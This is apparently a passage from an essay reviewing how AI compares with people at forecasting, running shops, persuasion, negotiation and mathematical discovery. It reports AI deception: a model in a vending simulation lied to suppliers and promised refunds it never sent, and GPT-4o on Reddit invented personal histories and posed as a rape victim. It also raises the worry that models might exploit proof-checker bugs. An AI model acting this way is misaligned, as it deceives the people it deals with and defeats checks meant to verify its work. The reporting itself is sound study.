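| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of a percent, far too small to distinguish from luck. In the spring the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins when they did better.

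The best individual professionals may still be ahead of the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team made it worse, and a team of all 274 averaged −12.08. This is a caution for Bostrom's idea of collective superintelligence, because combining many identical or similar mediocre forecasters did not produce a good one.

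Results from open competitions are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that, as of August 20, a bot led the summer's Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports that the founder of one company told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the claim. Such a record would be hard to explain by luck if the account had been chosen beforehand, but founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

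Even a perfect score on these questions would not make a machine a good strategist, because a strategist needs to know what would happen *if* a company cut its prices or a country closed a border. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts whether AI can make such *conditional forecasts* first in its list of remaining challenges. These forecasts are also hard to score, because if the company does cut its prices, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

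### Running a shop

Running a shop requires making forecasts, acting on them and surviving mistakes. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs, simulates such a business. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine. Over several months, it has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218, including the original $500, while a person who tried the task once ended with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that broke down, for instance when it sent someone to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived. In one run, Sonnet treated the business as closed, and when the simulation went on charging the daily fee, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. These breakdowns did not coincide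 with the model's working memory filling up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause.

Andon Labs later made the test harder, with a full simulated year, dishonest suppliers and customers who wanted refunds. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and it promised refunds that it never sent and lied to suppliers about what their rivals charged. This may have raised profits in a simulation that ended after a year, but a real shop would have had to deal with those customers afterwards.

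Those results are old by the field's standards, and newer models score far higher than Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index.

Anthropic has also let its models run a real shop in its San Francisco office, with Andon Labs' staff doing the physical work. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. It once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

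The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models had better tools for tracking customers and stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks when it lost money became rare.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to keep the shopkeeper disciplined, but this seems to have helped less than the checklists. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave out more refunds and store credit. Its late-night messages with the shopkeeper sometimes drifted into talk of eternal transcendence. Both ran on versions of Claude, so the chief executive had much the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper.

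An experienced shopkeeper would have avoided most of these mistakes. But the customers were employees of an AI company who enjoyed trying to trick the shop, and few kiosks have customers like that every day.

### Are leaders harder to replace than engineers?

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI would have a large advantage in short, well-measured tasks but a small one in long-range leadership. They accept that machines may become far better than people at processing information in many fields. But a company's ten-year plan can't be judged until most of the ten years have passed, unlike a bridge design, which can be judged before anyone builds it.

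Barak and Edelman ask readers to imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They think the second would have little or no advantage, because the first can use the same engineering talent. An AI chief executive would outperform a human one only by making long, intricate plans that no human could follow, like a queen sacrifice in chess that pays off twenty moves later. They doubt that such plans work outside games, because real events are so chaotic that beyond some point a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.

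They also expect long-range skill to be hard to train. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 60 percent of attempts at a 10-step task will reach the end. Only 0.6 percent of attempts at a 100-step task will, which leaves the system very little to learn from.

Barak and Edelman's evidence from people is the test scores of Swedish conscripts. Heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and members of parliament 0.7, while doctors scored 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership rewarded the ability to process information, leaders should come from the very top of the range.

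This last argument is weak. Medical schools select students largely by their marks, so doctors' scores partly reflect an entrance requirement. Boards and voters select for other qualities and may be bad at picking the best strategists.

Forecasting fits Barak and Edelman's argument better. AI first overtook human forecasters on questions about data series, and has only drawn level on those that need more judgement. But nearly all of these questions are settled within months, too soon to test the longer range at which Barak and Edelman expect machines to lose their advantage. The bots also closed most of a large gap within a year. If they stay level with professionals through the next several tournaments while improving at other tasks, that would suggest both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If they move well ahead, people were further from that limit than they seemed.

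The shops support the argument less than one might expect. The models failed because they gave away stock and lost track of deliveries, not because the future was unpredictable, and better models and simple procedures fixed much of that. Developers can also restart a simulated shop as often as a chess game, so a model can practise a simulated year of decisions in a few hours. The skill will carry over only as far as the simulated customers behave like real ones.

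Barak and Edelman touch on a further difficulty with their two firms in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat the program playing alone. Programs then improved so much that the human partner presumably became unnecessary. A chief executive with a better AI adviser could become unnecessary too. If the adviser is usually right, overruling it does harm on average, and a chief executive who never overrules it is only approving its decisions. This would take longer where advice is hard to check, and an executive also does things that an adviser can't, such as making promises that employees and banks believe.

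One of their readers objected to the division itself, because scientists also pursue programmes that take decades. The mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Good long-range strategy also doesn't have to be one intricate plan. A leader who makes slightly better decisions every week, and drops bad projects sooner, could be far ahead after ten years without having foreseen how those years would go.

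No experiment has yet compared AI and human leadership of large organizations over several years, and a convincing one would have to be very large. Suppose that firms' yearly growth typically varies by 20 percentage points for reasons unrelated to their leaders, and that AI leadership adds 2 points. Researchers would need about 800 firm-years on each side for the difference to be twice its standard error. They could get this by following a hundred companies run by AI and a hundred run by people for eight years, but the AI would be out of date within months.

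## Social skill: experiments on persuasion, negotiation and reading people

A chief executive with an excellent plan still has to get employees, customers and banks to go along with it. That takes social skill, which includes persuading people, negotiating, working out what others feel and earning their trust. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Of these skills, researchers have tested persuasion best, because they can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation.

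### Chatbots against debating champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with some of the most skilled human persuaders they could find. They ran four experiments with a total of 18,978 text conversations, and registered their plans beforehand so that they couldn't choose a favorable analysis later.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics, because ratings can drift even when nobody is trying to change them. If agreement rose by 14 points after a persuasive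 chat and by 1 point after a control chat, the persuader's effect would be 13 points.

| Persuaders | Who they were | Points they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
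| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average across all three.

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each group, except the random laypeople, could win £1,000. Despite these advantages, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The largest was 9.9 points, 4 points below that average. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after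 talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

The researchers coached the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. It showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

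### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people sometimes agree with an argument without acting on it. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

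Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The firm's own record supports this objection, since its 22,583 donors had given £824,297, or about £36.50 each, from their own money rather than from a bonus they had just received.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, the latter too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

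Surprisingly, a 15-minute chat still had some effect after so long, but the AI's lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

### A lead that came from volume

In the ordinary conversations, the AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the AI wrote about as much as the debaters had and took about as long. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

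They think the explanation is the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes. The AI made about 37 such claims in a normal conversation and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in average effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their suspicion that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes an earlier study by Hackenburg and others in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

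This account fits most of the results, but slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The number of claims also can't explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from about three per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters apparently persuaded more per claim, perhaps by choosing the right claims or by saying something useful in between. The rules may also have held the debaters back, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner could.

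Whether this counts as superior social skill depends on how the term is used. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the method doesn't matter, and Bostrom thinks speed is one of three ways a machine could be superintelligent. People also accept it as fair when debaters win by producing facts quickly.

But how a machine persuades affects where its lead should carry over. A machine that wins by writing five times as much loses that advantage when the reader stops after two lines. It also doesn't need to understand the other person especially well. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that in a study of 19 language models, tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and backgrounds did little, while including many facts helped a lot.

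When slowed to human speed, the AI still moved opinion by about 9.6 points, roughly twice as much as random laypeople did and about as much as coached champions did. No experiment here shows an AI outperforming the best humans without writing more than they do.

### Bargaining

In a negotiation, unlike in a persuasion experiment, each side is trying to change the other's mind and may be hiding the worst terms it would accept. People were still better than Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, at persuasion and deceit.

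Few studies have people bargain directly with current AI. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) describes one by Chen and Huang, in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with AI suppliers. In most versions, the outcomes resembled those between two people. The AI's clearest advantage was in getting higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two could exchange only formal offers, without conversation.

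In their own experiment, Fu and colleagues had people divide 100 points with either another person or an AI based on GPT. The players took turns making offers for up to three rounds, and delay reduced the value of their shares. A share agreed in the second round was worth 60 percent of its face value to the player who made the first offer and 40 percent to the other. People offered less to an AI than to a person. They became more willing to accept an unfair offer from the AI when its earnings might go to another participant. A machine may therefore start at a disadvantage because people feel less need to be fair to it, although the disadvantage would be smaller for a machine bargaining on a person's behalf.

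Evidence on whether stronger models bargain better is mixed. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people and four AI models negotiated a sale in which the seller could accept no less than $225,000. People opened near $230,000, the middle of the range acceptable to both sides, and settled there. The AI buyers all opened at $225,000, and some AI sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price despite instructions to keep it secret. People most often listened and asked sympathetic questions, which the models rarely did. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that stronger models were no better at negotiating, but some of the models it tested were small and are now old.

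Newer work suggests the opposite. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu had nine models act as buyers and sellers in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations, and found that more capable models created more value for the two sides to share. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who couldn't intervene once the bargaining began. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

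Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which Claude Opus 4.5 bargained for some employees and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 bargained for others. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

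All the negotiators in these two studies were AIs, so neither shows that an AI would negotiate better than a skilled person. The studies do suggest that general improvements in a model also make it better at negotiating, and that a person could regularly lose to a better negotiator without realizing it.

Success in negotiation may depend on manner as well as calculation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then met in over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. The paper reports that warmth was crucial to success, even though the agents were dealing only with one another. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) notes that many theories of negotiation recommend being very warm and very assertive at once. People rarely manage this, and they tend to slip when they are tired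 or the other side turns hostile. An AI can stay warm and assertive throughout, and begin the next negotiation unaffected by the last.

A simple sale limits how much even a very skilled negotiator can gain, however. If the seller in the $225,000 example would take no less and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, a perfect negotiator could do only $5,000 better than the midpoint, about 2 percent of the price. To gain more, it would have to find something else to trade or change what the other side was willing to accept.

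### Reading feelings and passing for human

In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. Some questions describe a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's idea, and ask which of several responses would work best. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for people in earlier studies that used the same tests.

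These tests measure knowledge about emotions. The question describes the situation, so the model doesn't have to notice that a colleague has gone quiet or find the right moment to speak. A person can know the best answer and still handle the conversation badly. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence from live conversations. Participants in their donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. They also rated it higher on every other quality the researchers asked about, so the empathy ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

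People value empathy less when they think it comes from a machine. In experiments that Matan Rubin and colleagues published in 2025, participants found supportive replies written by an AI more empathetic and comforting when the researchers said that a person had written them. An AI could therefore have less effect than a friend who said the same thing.

An AI could avoid this penalty by passing for human. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of this in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute versions of the test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

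To get this result, the researchers had to tell GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it as the human only 36 percent of the time. Imitating people is also a different skill from persuading them. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, participants rated it as more human but found its arguments weaker.

### What text between strangers leaves out

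Nearly all this evidence comes from short, typed exchanges between strangers. Trial lawyers and sales managers work mostly by speaking, often face to face, where tone, posture and reputation can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to doubt that speech would preserve the human advantage. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and listening carefully in video calls did not make people more persuasive. But none of those studies tested a superb speaker against a machine.

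Long relationships are even harder to test. A family can come to trust a doctor who has treated them for twenty years, but the experiments include no relationships like this. People can talk to AI companions every day, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that a growing body of research suggests these companions don't cure loneliness. They could still influence lonely people without making them less lonely.

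Trust seems to matter less for a single argument than one might expect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found that people were just as persuaded by a message when they knew an AI had written it. Yet in another study that Fu and colleagues review, people imagining a job negotiation expected to trust an AI counterpart less than a human one. These findings are compatible because readers can check an argument, or at least feel able to, whereas people accepting a job have to rely on promises about the future.

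None of these experiments tested leadership, which combines persuasion, negotiation and reading people. A manager has to settle quarrels, notice who is about to resign and ask people to make sacrifices on the basis of past promises. An AI might write a better speech than a human manager and still have trouble getting staff to work through a weekend.

### How much could a persuasive machine achieve?

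One argument is that a machine would need to be only slightly more persuasive than people, because it could talk to millions of them at once, would never tire and could try again with anyone who refused. Small shifts in votes can also decide close elections.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. In their experiments, chatbots running on older Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos once participants were talking to them. But when the researchers showed 8,253 people an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 to chat with an AI, only 73 (under 1%) made at least two statements to it.

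They also compared costs. The cheapest way to get a conversation was to pay members of a survey site, at about $2.39 per conversation. If 5% of conversations win a long-term supporter, gaining one takes 20 conversations and costs about $48. They estimated that online video advertisements cost $100 per supporter.

The advertisements look expensive only because Chen and colleagues assumed that they would be 1 percent as effective in real life as in the experiment, while the chatbot would keep its full experimental effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest guess among 12 specialists. Their median guess was 14 percent, which would lower the cost of the advertisements to about $7 per supporter, far less than the chatbot's.

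Reports from the 2026 midterm elections in the United States are in line with this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign that used chatbots to text voters, of whom 1.7 percent replied. Only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. (An hour is a demanding standard, given that 14 minutes was typical in the experiments.)

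Tadepalli also argues that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then underperformed the polls. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and the ads can't hold a conversation.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* concludes that an ordinary message with a large audience usually achieves more than a brilliant one with an ordinary audience. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose a machine wins over 2 in every 100 people it talks to and a human campaigner wins over 1. In an electorate of 10 million, a machine that reached 1 percent of voters would gain 2,000 votes, while campaigners who reached 20 percent would gain 20,000. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026)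 similarly predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult, because most people will still give political news little attention.

Linch gives this kind of real-world evidence more weight than the experiments, and puts current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping what whole communities believe. Linch also describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on a Reddit forum, where it changed more minds than about 98 percent of human users did. It invented personal histories and once posed as a rape victim, lies that few honest competitors would use. It also did not have to win people's attention, because the forum is for people who invite others to challenge their views.

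Getting attention is a serious obstacle for a campaign that has to interrupt strangers, but much less of one for an assistant that people already consult. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If such an assistant began to favour one side, it wouldn't have to buy an audience. However, its users might notice the slant and leave, and rival assistants could favour the other side. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects people to lose trust in models that give them invented facts, but the near-zero correlation between false claims and suspicion suggests that they might take a long time to find out.

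A machine could also try to persuade a few people whose decisions matter, such as a minister or the head of a company, without having to reach many others. However, the experiments mostly involved survey participants with no personal stake in the question, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). A minister has advisers, opponents and a career to lose, and can consult a different AI. Even a convinced minister would have to persuade colleagues, most of whom had never spoken to the machine.

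Repetition could matter more than any of this. An effect of 1.9 points remained several months after a single conversation. A hundred conversations with the same assistant might add up to a lasting change of opinion, or each might only restore what had faded since the last one. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions future experiments should answer.

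## Science: discoveries by AI and tests of research skill

A mathematical proof is right or wrong no matter who presents it, and a computer can often check it. This makes mathematics the easiest science in which to tell whether a machine has discovered something that people missed. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several problems that had been open for decades, and one that had been open for more than 150 years.

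### How many pairs of points can be one unit apart?

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours and each pair includes two points.

A shrunken grid has more pairs at distance 1. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edges has 12 others exactly 5 units away. Four are 5 steps along a row or column, and eight are 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, which gives about 6n pairs. Scaling down a distance of √325 to 1 instead gives each such point 24 partners. Bigger grids allow more partners, but the number grows extremely slowly.

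The best grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this must happen with every arrangement, which would mean that none could do much better than a grid. Mathematicians had known since 1984 that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3). That bound didn't rule out a much better arrangement, but most experts thought Erdős was right.

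In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is a tiny gain, since n^0.014 is only about 25 even when n is 10^100. But δ stays fixed as n grows, so the new arrangements eventually overtake any grid.

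The proof starts from a known link between grids and factorization. A grid point can stand for a *Gaussian integer*, a number of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 is the product of 2 + i and 2 − i. Multiplying either factor by itself or by the other gives 3 + 4i, 3 − 4i or 5, all of which lie 5 units from zero. Rotating each by quarter turns gives the 12 partners.

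The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create many more pairs at the same distance. It then proved that suitable systems exist, using theory that number theorists knew well but had not expected to apply to points on a plane.

Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. A group of outside mathematicians also checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

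They disagreed a little about how original it was. The number theorist Arul Shankar saw "original ingenious ideas" in it. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. According to the magazine's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, several experts thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer, because such proofs usually need new insights that help with other problems. This may also explain why so few people had looked for a counterexample.

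### From July to November

The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. One such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches a tiny region around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first.

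In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It is a map in three variables that has a constant determinant but no inverse, because it sends different points to the same place. Monash Lens took the title of *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* from his casual announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that work by Claude Fable led to the map.

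Anyone with algebra software can repeat the check, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* (Quantum Calculus) gives the code. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the map is very quick to verify, but that trying vast numbers of formulas by brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

The cost of such results varies enormously. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, puts the total computing cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. In September the company used roughly 10,000 AI agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluid flow, can break down. In the solution it found, part of the fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time. This result cost "millions of dollars", at least ten thousand times the average for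 the August results. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on September 1, a week before the announcement.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

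### A breakthrough with no practical use

Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any choice of guests satisfies a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". With n possible guests, there are 2^n choices. The hypothesis was that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

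Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly 2 to the power of

n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

multiplied by some constant. For large n this exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false.

The discovery changed what theorists believe about hard problems, but the improvement is useless in practice. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is still 97 percent of n. It falls to half of n only when there are 2^256 variables, a 78-digit number. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the one programmers already use.

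### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. If it is true, a standard formula estimates the number of primes below 10^20 (about 2.2 × 10^18) to within one part in 100 million, and is similarly accurate for larger numbers. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

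Even when a proof checker correctly confirms a long argument, people can be misled if the argument proves the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people also ran the code and got the same result, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

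Breitner (2026) wrote one of those checkers and explains why in *Riemann con leche*. AI models had recently become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had never seen one try this unless asked to. His new checker therefore comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

### How much did people contribute?

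| Result | What people did | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Supplied the problem, then checked and sharpened the proof | Outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture | One suggested the question and another worked with the model | Routine algebra |
| OpenAI's October results | Mostly wrote one prompt per problem | Proof code for some of the papers |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic's version) | Nothing toward the core algorithm | Lean |
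| Riemann hypothesis | Guided the model for months | Lean and independent checkers |

The most famous result, on the Riemann Hypothesis, also needed the most human help. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because a brilliant mathematician shaped the work throughout. Alpöge's own statement, reprinted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), partly supports this. He writes that he guided the work to the right setting, but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

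Marcus's claim is now hard to test because later models can learn from the published proof. The other results show that Alpöge's degree of guidance isn't always necessary. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal Claude model with the discovery, and the company says the model found the core algorithm with no human input. The August results involved an intermediate level of human involvement, since the model found the arguments and people worked with it to write them up.

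AI discoveries also build on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's work on fluid flow, and a related result that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced 12 hours earlier, relied heavily on work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba. Nearly every mathematical proof uses older ones. The record therefore compares AI that could draw on everything people had already discovered with people who had the same knowledge but less time and patience. This comparison is reasonable for predicting what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence would have that knowledge too.

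### What a list of successes hides

The model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 previously unsolved problems, or roughly 9 percent. The share of complete solutions is lower, because some of the papers report only partial progress. But the model mostly got a single prompt per problem, and repeated attempts might have raised the rate.

Without the 4,000, readers would know only about the successes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says in a Decoder article on another OpenAI result that the companies attack many open problems at once and report "only" the ones they solve. He expects more such successes on problems that need only existing theory and a lot of patience, but thinks these are a small proportion of open problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests in Scientific American that some problems are actually easy, but their reputation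 for difficulty keeps people away.

Any list of open problems is also biased against people, because it leaves out everything they have already solved. Suppose that people and a machine can each solve 60 percent of 1,000 problems, and that whether one solves a problem is independent of whether the other does. If people go first, they solve 600. The machine then solves 240 of the remaining 400, and appears better than the whole profession on those 240. If the machine had gone first, people would have solved 240 of the problems it couldn't. A fair comparison would require giving both the same new problems.

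*First Proof*, a challenge that mathematicians launched in early 2026, comes closer to this. It sets research problems whose solutions the organizers know but have not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers the company's attempts at all ten problems in the first batch. The rules exclude human mathematical help, but experts gave some feedback on OpenAI's attempts, which again makes it harder to judge how much the model contributed.

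The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence against the suspicion that companies pick easy problems. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of very capable AI, so critics cannot say that Anthropic chose it after seeing which problems turned out to be easy. Still, this is one problem, and the proof took months of expert guidance.

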